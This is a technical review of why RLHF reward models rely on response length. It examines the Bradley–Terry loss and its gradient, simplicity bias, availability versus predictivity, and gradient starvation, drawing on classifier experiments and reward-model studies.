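# Simplicity bias and gradient starvation as explanations for reward model shortcuts

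## How reward models are trained, and why their reliance on length needs explaining

A reward model is a neural network, usually a modified language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring the response's quality. Developers train it on comparisons between responses and then use it in place of human judges, most often in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that turns a network trained to predict text into an assistant. The scores tend to track the length of a response, regardless of the quality of its content. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) lists reports of this flaw from the first uses of RLHF on language models to the present. Length here is a shortcut feature, meaning a cue that predicts the training labels but is not what developers want to measure.

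Two general findings about neural networks might explain why reward models rely on length. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to use the simplest predictive feature and neglect more complex ones. Gradient starvation occurs when one feature loses training signal because another already fits the examples they share. Both findings come from work on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and it is not obvious that they apply to reward models.

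The flaw matters because of what developers do with the scores. In RLHF a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A simpler method, best-of-N sampling, generates N responses and keeps the one with the top score. Either way, a small bonus for length turns into longer answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how far this goes by replacing the learned reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On a dialogue dataset called RLCD, the language model trained this way beat its own starting point in 64% of simulated comparisons. Training with the real reward model gave 63%. (Language models did the judging, and they may favour length themselves.)

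### From a response to a score

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The labels may come from paid annotators, votes on a forum such as Stack Exchange, or an automatic procedure. They record which response won, but not why it won or how clearly.

To build the model, developers usually start from a trained language model. Such a model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes for each token a long vector of numbers, the hidden state, from which it would normally predict the next token. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard change: attach a small linear layer that reads the hidden state at the last token and outputs one number. Writing $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $h(x,y)$ for that last hidden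 state, the score is

$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y) + b,$$

a weighted sum of the entries of $h$ plus a constant. Training adjusts both the weights $w$ and the network underneath that computes $h$. Whatever the network can detect about a response, its length or a mistake in its third step, has to pass through this one vector to affect the score.

The labels are comparisons and the output is a single score, so something has to connect the two. That link is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which analysts have long used to rank sports teams from match results. Under it, the probability that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected response $y_r$ is

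$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma(m), \qquad m = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r),$$

where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ is the sigmoid function and $m$ is the margin. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a margin of 3 gives about 95%. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Every response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution.

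The same paper points to an important difference between sport and reward modelling. In a public league table of chatbots, 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each, which is enough to estimate a separate strength for every model. A response in a preference dataset is typically compared only once, which is too little to estimate its strength, so its score has to come from features it shares with other responses. In the simplest version, where the score is a weighted sum of known features, the procedure reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. A reward model is a much larger version of that regression that can also construct its own features, which is why it can end up relying on the wrong ones.

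### The loss and its gradient

Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed label:

$$L = -\log \sigma(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}).$$

Differentiating with respect to the margin gives

$$\frac{dL}{dm} = -\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}} = -(1 - \sigma(m)),$$

and the chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to all the network's adjustable parameters $\theta$, in the form that Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, take as their starting point:

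$$\nabla_\theta L = -(1-\sigma(m))\,\nabla_\theta\big[r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big].$$

The term in brackets sets the direction of the update, which widens the gap between the two scores. The update is scaled by the factor in front, the residual, which is one minus the probability the model already gives to the correct label.

The residual is 0.50 at a margin of 0, 0.27 at 1 and 0.05 at 3, so a pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 3 has about a tenth of the weight of a pair with a margin of 0. Confident mistakes have the most weight, with a residual of 0.95 at a margin of −3. Once the model has fitted a pair well, that pair contributes almost nothing more to training, whichever feature produced the fit. If the longer response is also the correct one and length alone has already produced a margin of 3, the pair provides very little further training signal for recognising correctness.

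The gradient also depends only on differences within a pair. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves the margin unchanged, so, as Lamparth and colleagues note, comparisons can determine a reward only up to an arbitrary shift for each prompt. For the linear layer, the gradient with respect to $w$ is the residual times $h(x,y_r) - h(x,y_c)$, so any entry of the hidden state that is the same for both responses cancels. When two responses are equally polite, or equally wrong, the pair provides no signal about politeness or error, but two responses almost always differ in length, so nearly every pair can provide a signal about length.

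In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model apply simple rules to thousands of human comparisons, then counted how often each rule applied and how often it picked the response people preferred. On PRISM, a dataset with annotators from many backgrounds, the rule "pick the overly lengthy response" applied to 96.9% of pairs and matched the label in 57.7% of those. A rule favouring numbered lists applied to only 17.7% of pairs but matched the label in 71.6% of them.

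These numbers can be used to estimate how strongly the gradient pushes on each rule's weight early in training. Each rule's input is +1 when it favours the chosen response, −1 when it favours the rejected one and 0 when it does not apply. At first all margins are near zero and all residuals near 0.5, so the average push is half the rule's coverage times the gap between its hit and miss rates. That is 0.5 × 0.969 × (0.577 − 0.423), or about 0.075, for length and about 0.038 for lists. Length is the less accurate cue, but it starts with about twice the push because it applies to nearly every pair. This toy calculation treats both cues as ready-made inputs of equal size, which a real hidden state need not provide, and it describes only the first steps of training. Those steps may count for more than usual in reward models, because they are commonly trained for a single pass through the data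 to avoid overfitting, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### Predictivity, reliance and justified reliance

Discussions of "length bias" often conflate three quantities. Predictivity is how reliably length indicates the label in the training data. Reliance is how much the trained model's score changes when only length changes. The third quantity is how much reliance the labels justify. Showing that a reward model relies too much on length requires comparing the last two, but most published numbers measure something slightly different.

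Length's predictivity is easy to measure, and it is low. Always guessing that the longer response is preferred was right 57.7% of the time on PRISM, which is typical, and 57.1% on Chatbot Arena, a set of crowdsourced votes. In the older datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined, the same rule was right for 59.6% of Stack Exchange pairs, 63.1% of RLCD pairs, and 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, a question-answering set. Yet the reward model's scores on WebGPT correlated with length at 0.72.

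That last number is a correlation between score and length, which does not by itself show that the model relies on length. If the helpful answers in a test set also happen to be long, a reward model that responded only to helpfulness would still give long answers higher scores. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a model's sensitivity to an attribute as a causal effect, the average change in reward from changing that attribute alone. It estimates this effect by having a language model rewrite a response with the attribute changed, then rewrite the result to change it back, and comparing the scores of the two rewrites. Rewriting has side effects, such as corrected typos, that would bias a comparison with the original, but both rewrites share them. The method is valid if the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if they add to the reward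 without interacting with anything else. Lamparth and colleagues use a measure that takes less computation, the coefficients of the best linear fit of the score to a list of measured features. It controls only for the listed features and depends on the set of responses used to compute it, so a model can have a small coefficient on a benchmark and a large one on the text that a language model later learns to write.

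Justified reliance is the hardest to determine, but it can be calculated exactly in one artificial case. If two responses differ only in length and labels favour the longer one with probability $p$, the expected loss is lowest when the margin $m$ satisfies $\sigma(m) = p$, so $m = \log(p/(1-p))$. For 57.7% this is 0.31. The same calculation gives 0.92 for the list rule, at 71.6%, so a model that fitted both rules well would give lists a larger margin than length, reversing the order of those early pushes.

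In real preference pairs, longer answers often win for good reasons. They may contain more of what the user asked for. A model that could recognise this extra content directly would need to put less weight on length, perhaps none, though zero may not be the right target. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a method for removing length bias, but its limitations section leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length and notes that users sometimes explicitly ask for long answers. Lamparth and colleagues conclude from their literature survey that part of the correlation between reward and length reflects real informativeness, and they cite evidence that the relationship flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens.

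*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared how strongly reward models' choices and human votes correlate with response length, using models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters trained on up to 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. The models' choices tracked length more closely than the votes did at every size, though the excess tended to shrink with more data and larger models. This suggests that the models rely too much on length, but the comparison overstates the problem, because turning scores into yes-or-no choices exaggerates a weak preference even when it is well founded. For example, if length is the only usable cue and the training labels favour the longer response 57% of the time, a model will pick the most winners by always choosing the longer response. Its choices then correlate perfectly with length while the labels correlate at 0.14, even though its score margin on each pair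 could be 0.28, which is perfectly calibrated to the labels.

It cannot reverse one, however, which makes a result from Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, harder to dismiss. They built pairs of responses that differed mainly in one surface feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and collected human and model preferences on them. Averaged over the five features, the presence of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with the human choice and +0.36 with the reward model's choice. The sample was small, with 100 pairs per feature and three human judgements per pair. The average also hides that a stronger model preference for a feature did not always mean more disagreement with people. Models picked the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the models disagreed least with the human majority on this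 feature. They picked the verbose version only 60.1% of the time, but disagreed with people more often.

Current reward models also vary more in how they treat length than the phrase "length bias" suggests. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems with an incorrect answer, a concise correct one of about 170 words and a padded correct one of about 480. A model indifferent to length should prefer the correct answer equally often in both versions, and none of the five did. An older model rewarded the padding. Several of the newest penalised it, sometimes ranking a wrong answer above a long correct one, which Fein and colleagues link to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity. Whether a model favours or penalises length evidently depends on the data, but a theory is needed to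 explain why it relies on length at all when it could use correctness.

### Five candidate explanations

Length is a weak cue that predicts the preferred response in only about 56 to 63% of pairs, and the underlying network can already recognise a great deal about a text's content. Yet length can still outweigh quality in the reward model's score. There are five possible explanations to examine, and more than one of them could be true.

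- Simplicity bias: length is much easier for a network to extract than correctness, so training settles on it first and may never get far beyond it.
- Gradient starvation: once length has produced a good margin on the pairs where it points the right way, their residuals shrink and quality features lose the signal that those pairs would have supplied.
- Maximum margin: even if training runs to the end on separable data (data that the model can classify without error), the logistic loss steers towards the solution with the widest margin for a given size of weights, and a shortcut that varies strongly can supply margin more cheaply than quality can.
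- Pair distance: the size of each update grows with the distance between the two responses' hidden states as well as with the residual, so pairs that differ in obvious ways dominate pairs that differ by one decisive mistake.
- Statistics alone: a network measures length almost perfectly and quality only with noise, so the best available predictor puts weight on length whatever route training takes to reach it.

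## Simplicity bias: networks favour the feature that is easiest to extract

If length is far easier for a network to extract than correctness, a reward model could depend on length even when length only weakly predicts the labels. The best evidence for this idea comes from classifiers trained on artificial data, where researchers could control how hard each feature was to use.

### Networks that ignored all but the simplest feature

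Researchers had long described neural networks as biased towards simple functions without defining "simple" precisely. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature's complexity as the smallest number of linear pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. In their simplest feature, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so one linear piece separates them. In a "slab" feature, the two classes alternate along the line. Five slabs need four linear pieces and seven slabs need six, although all of these features predict the label perfectly.

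Gradient descent finds the linear feature first because every example pushes the weight on that feature in the same direction. With three slabs, one class sits at 0 and the other at −1 and +1, so the pushes from the two outer groups largely cancel. The network gets little signal from the slabs until it has units that respond to both ends. Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, showing that after a few steps of training, the weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the slab feature by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs.

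Their main experiment used inputs with 50 coordinates, one linear and 49 with five slabs each, mixed together by a random rotation. To test which features a trained network relied on, they scrambled a feature by replacing its values with those from randomly chosen examples, which breaks its link with the label but keeps its overall distribution. They then measured AUC, which is 1.0 when the network's outputs separate the two classes perfectly and 0.5 when they do no better than chance. Scrambling the linear feature reduced AUC to 0.5, while scrambling all 49 slab features at once left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the outputs. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and a wide network still did not use the slabs when there were 249 of them. When the data did not contain the linear feature, the same kinds of network learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

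The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit (0 or 1) on top of a photograph (a car or a truck), so that either half revealed the label. Four standard image classifiers used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

The closest parallel to length is an experiment in which the simple feature was also less reliable. It predicted the label 95% of the time, while each seven-slab feature predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. They scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training data, so they had apparently memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning a seven-slab feature, which had none. Tuning the learning rate and other settings did not help.

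Reward models cannot be this extreme. Any model that predicts preferences more accurately than length alone must also use other features. Length is also a far weaker cue than a feature that is right 95% of the time. Explaining length bias therefore requires a theory in which ease of extraction and reliability trade off by degrees.

### Availability against predictivity

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built such a theory by weighing a feature's predictivity against its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. Their data generator sets the two independently. For each example with label $y = \pm 1$ it draws a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$ from

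$$(z_s, z_c)\,|\,y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\left( y\,(\mu_s, \mu_c),\; \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \sigma_{sc} \\ \sigma_{sc} & 1 \end{bmatrix} \right).$$

The further $\mu$ is from zero, the more often the sign of the feature matches the label. A $\mu$ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and 1.04 gives 85%. The generator then turns the two features into an input with 100 coordinates,

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

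where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions. The factor $\alpha$, which they call amplification, controls how much of the input's variation comes from each feature. A second control, nesting, passes a feature through one or more layers of a random nonlinear network before adding it to the input, so a classifier has to undo those layers to recover it.

A good classifier should rely partly on an informative shortcut, so Hermann and colleagues compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier. They scored reliance from −1 (core feature only) to +1 (shortcut only) and defined shortcut bias as the network's score minus the optimal classifier's. For example, if the core feature has a predictivity of 90%, the shortcut has a predictivity of 85%, and their correlation is 0.6, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut.

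The networks departed from this optimum by favouring the more available feature. Networks with eight layers preferred it when both features were 90% predictive. With enough amplification they preferred it even when it was less predictive, and one network that Hermann and colleagues plot had a shortcut bias of 0.53. The bias grew with depth and was larger in networks with nonlinear units (ReLU or tanh) than in linear ones. Networks also favoured a lightly nested feature over a deeply nested one. In an image test, the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, and the size of each shape determined how available its colour was. A standard image classifier relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was four times as large as the square, even if that colour was less predictive. These networks minimised squared error, so the bias does not depend on the logistic loss that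 reward models use.

To explain the effect of nonlinearity, Hermann and colleagues analysed very wide networks with two layers. Kernel regression, which predicts from similarities between examples, approximates how such networks learn. They asked how sensitive a network's predictions are to small changes in the scale of each feature. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their availability. In a ReLU network the difference between the two sensitivities has the same sign as

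$$\alpha_s^2\mu_s^2 - \alpha_c^2\mu_c^2,$$

so the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and $\mu$. Availability can make up for weak predictivity, at a definite exchange rate. If length is right 57.7% of the time ($\mu = 0.19$) and a quality feature is right 75% of the time ($\mu = 0.67$), length comes out ahead once its amplification is about 3.5 times as large.

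That figure is only a rough guide. The proof uses an approximation to the ReLU kernel and assumes tightly clustered data. The difference between the features also appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure of sensitivity, so the proof establishes only the direction of the bias, and the evidence that the bias is large comes from the experiments.

### How much data it takes to leave a shortcut behind

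Neither set of experiments shows how the preference changes as the training set grows. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer this by treating learning as data compression. Suppose someone has to transmit the labels of $N$ examples in as few bits as possible. They first describe a predictive model, at a cost of $L$ bits, and then correct its errors, at an average cost of $D$ bits per label beyond what the best possible predictor would need. The total is $L + ND$. A shortcut model has a small $L$ and a large $D$, so it is the cheaper choice for small datasets. The two costs are equal at

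$$N^* = \frac{L_c - L_s}{D_s - D_c},$$

with $s$ for the shortcut model and $c$ for the core one. Beyond that point the core model is cheaper.

To estimate $L$ for a real network, Marty and colleagues trained it on growing amounts of data and added up the excess loss until it converged. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. They tested the theory on images of coloured digits, where the digit's shape determined the label and its colour was an easier but unreliable cue. As the training set grew, networks switched from using colour to using shape. Across settings with different noise and complexity, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts that they drop one feature entirely for another.

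An invented example shows how this could work for preference data. If length predicts the label correctly 57.7% of the time, knowing which response is longer saves 0.017 bits per label. A quality rule that is right 75% of the time saves 0.189 bits. If the quality rule requires 10,000 more bits to learn, it becomes the better choice after about 58,000 pairs. If noisy labels reduce its accuracy to 65%, that point comes after about 205,000 pairs. On this account, small and noisy preference datasets should produce the strongest length bias. The WorldPM results fit this, since the excess correlation with length tended to shrink with more data. However, the statistical account gives reasons to doubt that data alone can remove it.

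More data did not always help in Marty and colleagues' experiments. They also added small watermarks to the images. These were highly predictive in training but hard to learn, because the network had to memorise many patterns. With a large enough training set, networks switched from using the shape of the digit to using the watermarks. A reward model with enough data might likewise stop relying on length and then learn more intricate habits of its particular annotators, which would not generalise to other people.

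### The optimiser changes the bias

The order in which a network learns its features also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method used in much of the theory, with Adam, long the default for deep networks, and Muon, a newer method used to train DeepSeek-V4. In simplified linear networks, gradient descent learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest, while a simplified form of Muon learns them all at the same rate.

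A strong feature is not necessarily a shortcut, as Dragutinović and colleagues showed in an experiment with handwritten digits. Each training image contained a digit and a single bright pixel whose position also identified the digit. They then tested the networks on images in which the pixel's position matched the wrong digit. At the standard brightness, the network trained with SGD mostly classified images by the digit, while the one trained with Muon mostly used the pixel. As they made the pixel brighter, SGD lost its advantage and Muon did better. SGD therefore helps when the quality feature is a stronger signal than the shortcut, and hurts when it is weaker.

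This weakens the case for simplicity bias in reward models, because developers of large language models generally use Adam or its relatives. Dragutinović and colleagues report that Adam also lacks SGD's one-at-a-time learning, and that it sometimes relied on the pixel more than SGD did. We therefore can't safely argue that reward models must learn length first because gradient descent learns the strongest feature first. However, the preference for available features does not seem to need SGD, since Hermann and colleagues found it in image experiments that used Adam.

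### Why length should be easy to extract and correctness hard

Length is among the easiest features for a language model to extract. A reward model computes its score from the hidden state at the last token. The two responses in a pair share a prompt, so their last tokens differ in position by exactly the difference in response length, measured in tokens. Any information about position in that hidden state is therefore also information about length.

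Such a trace of length takes little computation. Language models build each hidden state with attention, which takes a weighted average over earlier tokens. If one attention unit spreads its weight evenly over $n$ tokens, the first token gets a share of $1/n$, which is a measure of length. Pretraining also encourages the network to track length, because predicting where a text ends depends partly on how long it has run so far.

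Length also varies a great deal, and one answer may be three times as long as another. The longer answer usually has more sentences, paragraphs and list items, each of which also indicates its length. Hermann and colleagues count this kind of repetition as amplification, comparable to the large circle in their images. Length differs in nearly every pair, whereas any particular kind of quality matters only in some.

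Correctness has almost none of these advantages. A single wrong sign can ruin a long calculation while changing one token out of hundreds. To detect the mistake, the network has to compute what should have been there from the prompt and the earlier steps, then carry the result forward to the last position. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, correctness is a deeply nested feature with little amplification. Errors also have no common surface form. A false date looks nothing like a faulty proof, so training pairs that help a network detect one may help little with the other.

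A possible difficulty is that the final layer of a reward model is linear, and Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks have little or no bias. But reward training also changes the nonlinear network underneath. Even a linear layer learns large features faster. Suppose that a feature with value $z$ moves the hidden state by $\alpha z$ along some direction. At the start of training, when all residuals are about equal, a gradient step increases the weight along that direction in proportion to $\alpha\mu$, and the effect of that weight on the score is proportional to $\alpha$ again. The feature's early contribution to the margin therefore grows with $\alpha^2\mu$. With the same numbers as before, length moves ahead once its amplification is about 1.9 times that of the quality feature, instead of 3.5 times. Given enough training a linear layer can correct this, but reward models typically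 see their data only once. (Adam rescales the step for each parameter, which should reduce the effect.)

Direct evidence for this argument from reward models is limited. Fein and colleagues fitted probes, small models that read a property from a network's internal states, to detect length in several reward models, and used them to correct the scores. Even in the Skywork reward models, which their developers had trained to have no length bias, the probes detected a slight penalty on long responses and partly reversed it, by amounts that increased with length. So these models still carried usable information about length, although the corrections were small, below 10% for shorter responses. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between length and the scores of a standard reward model, and states that the training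 data contained no explicit preference for length. A method designed to remove the bias reduced the correlation only to 0.47. Such correlations would be expected if length were highly available, but they do not establish that the models rely on it.

### Do pretrained models escape the bias?

Most of this evidence comes from small networks that start with random weights. A complex feature is hard for such a network to learn because the network has to build everything needed to detect it. A reward model starts from a language model that has already learned about grammar, facts and reasoning, so correctness might be nearly as easy for it to extract as length. Marty and colleagues argue similarly that pretraining already provides part of the description of a complex feature, so a model should need less data to switch away from a shortcut.

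Older experiments with language models support this objection. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested RoBERTa on sentences that a grammatical rule and a surface cue classified equally well. Models tended to follow the grammatical rule only after pretraining on a great deal of text. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave two GPT-3 models a few labelled examples in the prompt that fitted more than one rule. When the labels matched both sentiment and sentence length, both models generally classified new text by sentiment. This is not a test of reward training, because prompting does not change a model's weights, but it shows that length is not automatically the easiest cue for a language model.

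How easy a feature is to extract depends on the model as well as the data. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2022) measured how well different models could tell apart pairs of image categories. The order of difficulty varied between models, and a simple measure of the distance between categories explained only about 6% of the variation in accuracy. We therefore cannot use slabs that are hard for a small network to judge how hard correctness is for a modern language model.

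Pretraining seems to change which features are easy to extract but not the network's preference for easy features. Lovering and colleagues found evidence for this in 2021. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarises their work as showing that a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model can be predicted from how easily the feature can be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain. These factors are close to what Hermann and colleagues call availability and predictivity. The 2023 paper found a similar preference in models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

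Experiments on frozen networks isolate the effect more cleanly, because the features are fixed and training only affects which ones the classifier uses. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) took an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained only a small classifier on its 2,048 output features. On a two-class task, the classifier was 93.1% accurate and depended almost entirely on a single direction among those features. Accuracy was still 89.9% when they replaced everything outside that direction with the features of another image, but fell to 49.5% when they replaced only that direction. A separate classifier could still do well using the remaining directions, so the first had left useful information unused.

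Hermann and colleagues ran a related test with the same type of pretrained network. They trained a new output layer to classify birds on images where the background was also correlated with the species group. The layer still relied on the background, but less when they added noise to the background or removed parts of it. Pretraining reduced this reliance but did not remove it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained classifiers on the internal states of networks that had already learned both an easy and a hard feature. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied strongly on the easy one. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the case of a reward model that can already recognise correctness, although the networks were small and the features artificial.

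Unlike training on top of a frozen network, full fine-tuning can also change the features themselves, though in practice it may not change them much. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) found that fine-tuning BERT, another early language model, mostly affected the top few layers and did not erase what the model had learned about language. If that also holds for much larger models, a reward model should mostly use features that were already easy to extract before reward training.

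More recent evidence from language models is suggestive but indirect. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) identified training examples that a small model learned late, then gave them extra weight when fine-tuning pretrained models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Accuracy on mathematical reasoning rose by up to 18% in relative terms. They attribute the gain to weaker simplicity bias, but extra training on hard problems could help for other reasons. They also did not train reward models.

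The choice of starting model may matter more than pretraining itself. When GPT-3 models had to judge how two texts were related, the base model tended to use shallow cues such as shared words, while a version trained to follow instructions tended to use meaning. A reward model also compares two texts when it judges whether a response answers its prompt. So if availability drives length bias, and two reward models are trained on the same pairs, the one whose starting network makes correctness easier to extract relative to length should rely less on length. Researchers could measure how easy each feature is to extract before any reward training, by counting how many labelled examples a probe needs to learn it.

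## Gradient starvation: once one feature fits the data, the others get little training signal

Simplicity bias can explain why a reward model learns to use length early, but not why it would fail to learn about quality afterwards, since using another predictive feature should still lower the loss. Gradient starvation is one proposed explanation. Pairs that length already fits have small residuals, so they contribute little gradient for learning about quality.

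### Frequent features and rare ones

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term while studying a network with one hidden layer. In their set-up, every example of one class contains feature A, and a fraction $f$ of those examples also contains feature B. The other class contains neither, so either feature identifies the class with certainty. They supposed that training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$, and calculated the probability it would then give to an input containing only B. Under some assumptions about the initial weights, this is at most

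$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-f\log((1-\delta)/\delta)}}.$$

If feature B occurs in a tenth of the examples and training continues until the network reaches 99.99% confidence, the network will have at most 72% confidence on an input that contains only B, even though B is conclusive evidence.

Frequency alone explains part of this. The bound means that the network's output for B is at most $f$ times its output for A, the ratio we would expect if B received updates from a fraction $f$ of the examples. Starvation lowers the output for B further. Every example with B also contains A, so the margins of these examples grow faster than those of examples with A alone, and their residuals become smaller. No training example contains only B, so none keeps a large residual from which the network could learn B.

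In the same paper, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats and trained a standard network on the altered images. It classified altered test images perfectly but got only 43.2% of the original ones right. They attribute the failure to frequency, because the brightness cue is in every image and whiskers are only in some. But brightness is also one of the easiest features to extract, so simplicity bias predicts the same result.

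### A formal definition

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, replaced frequency with a more general quantity, the strength of a feature. Their theory covers very wide networks, whose parameters move so little during training that the output is nearly a linear function of them. For each training example, take the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters and multiply it by the label, +1 or −1. Stacking these rows gives a matrix, which a singular value decomposition splits into three parts:

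$$Y\Phi = U S V^\top.$$

Each column of $V$ is a direction in parameter space, which the paper calls a feature. The matching singular value $s_j$ is the feature's strength. The matching column of $U$ gives how much of the feature each example contains, with a negative entry where the feature points to the wrong label. The network's response to the feature, $z_j$, is the sum of the network's margins on all the examples, each weighted by the example's entry in that column.

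Training minimises the logistic loss plus weight decay, a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on the size of the parameters. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger lowers the response to $j$ at the optimum, marked with a star:

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0.$$

The name suggests something that happens during training, but the definition concerns only where training ends. Their formula for the optimum shows how the two are connected. Writing $\alpha_k$ for the residual of example $k$,

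$$z_j^* = \frac{s_j^2}{\lambda}\sum_k u_{kj}\,\alpha_k^*.$$

The final response to a feature is proportional to the total residual of the examples that contain it. When a stronger feature raises the margins on those examples, their residuals fall, and so does the response to the weaker feature. If the two features never occur in the same example, strengthening one does not affect the response to the other.

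Pezeshki and colleagues' main theorem covers the smallest case, two examples and two features. Each feature belongs mostly to one example, with a small overlap $\delta$. If feature 1 is stronger, strengthening it further lowers the response to feature 2. The proof assumes the linear regime, weight decay that is small compared with the features' strengths, and an overlap so small that only terms proportional to $\delta$ matter. It therefore shows the direction of the effect for weakly coupled features, but not that the effect is large. In a numerical example with a much larger overlap of 0.6, they raised the strength of feature 1 from 2 to 6 while holding that of feature 2 at 2, and the response to feature 2 again fell.

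An experiment with two crescent-shaped groups of points also illustrates when starvation sets in. When no straight line could separate the groups, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points opened a narrow gap between the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Weight decay, dropout and a switch to Adam did not restore the curved boundary. The network's behavior changed because the shift made the data separable by one feature, so the loss could approach zero without the other.

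Other researchers have since used "gradient starvation" more loosely. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026), for instance, uses it to describe common, easy words taking up most of the gradient while rare, decisive words get little. Here, different parts of the data compete, which can happen even if no two features appear in the same example.

### Spectral decoupling and the tests on images

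If starvation comes from residuals that vanish, a remedy is to stop them from vanishing. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs:

$$L = \sum_k \log(1+e^{-m_k}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k \hat{y}_k^2.$$

Here $\hat y_k$ is the output on example $k$ and $m_k$ is the margin, which has the same absolute value. In a linearised network that can set each margin separately, the optimum satisfies $\lambda m_k = 1-\sigma(m_k)$ for every example, regardless of how strong the features are. With $\lambda = 0.1$, each margin is about 1.6. A network can lower the loss on a hard example by relying more on a feature it already uses or by learning another one. The first option also increases the margins of examples the network has already fitted, which increases the penalty.

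Pezeshki and colleagues' best-known test uses Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong. Colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training sets, but only 10% of the time in the test set. Ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. When they removed the digits and left only the misleading colour, the networks trained with and without spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour. Spectral decoupling had made the network much less confident in colour, so the shape of the digit could outweigh it.

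This result is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks. If the two training sets are the same size, colour predicts the training labels 85% of the time and shape only 75%. The best classifier for the training data would follow colour whenever the two conflict, and it would score 10% on the test. Ordinary training can therefore fail here without gradient starvation. The network trained with spectral decoupling was only 70.0% accurate on its training data, below what colour alone would give, so it relied on shape more than the training labels justified. Pezeshki and colleagues also used test performance to choose the settings for spectral decoupling, including the step at which the penalty began. They acknowledge this and say they were probing how much control the method offers.

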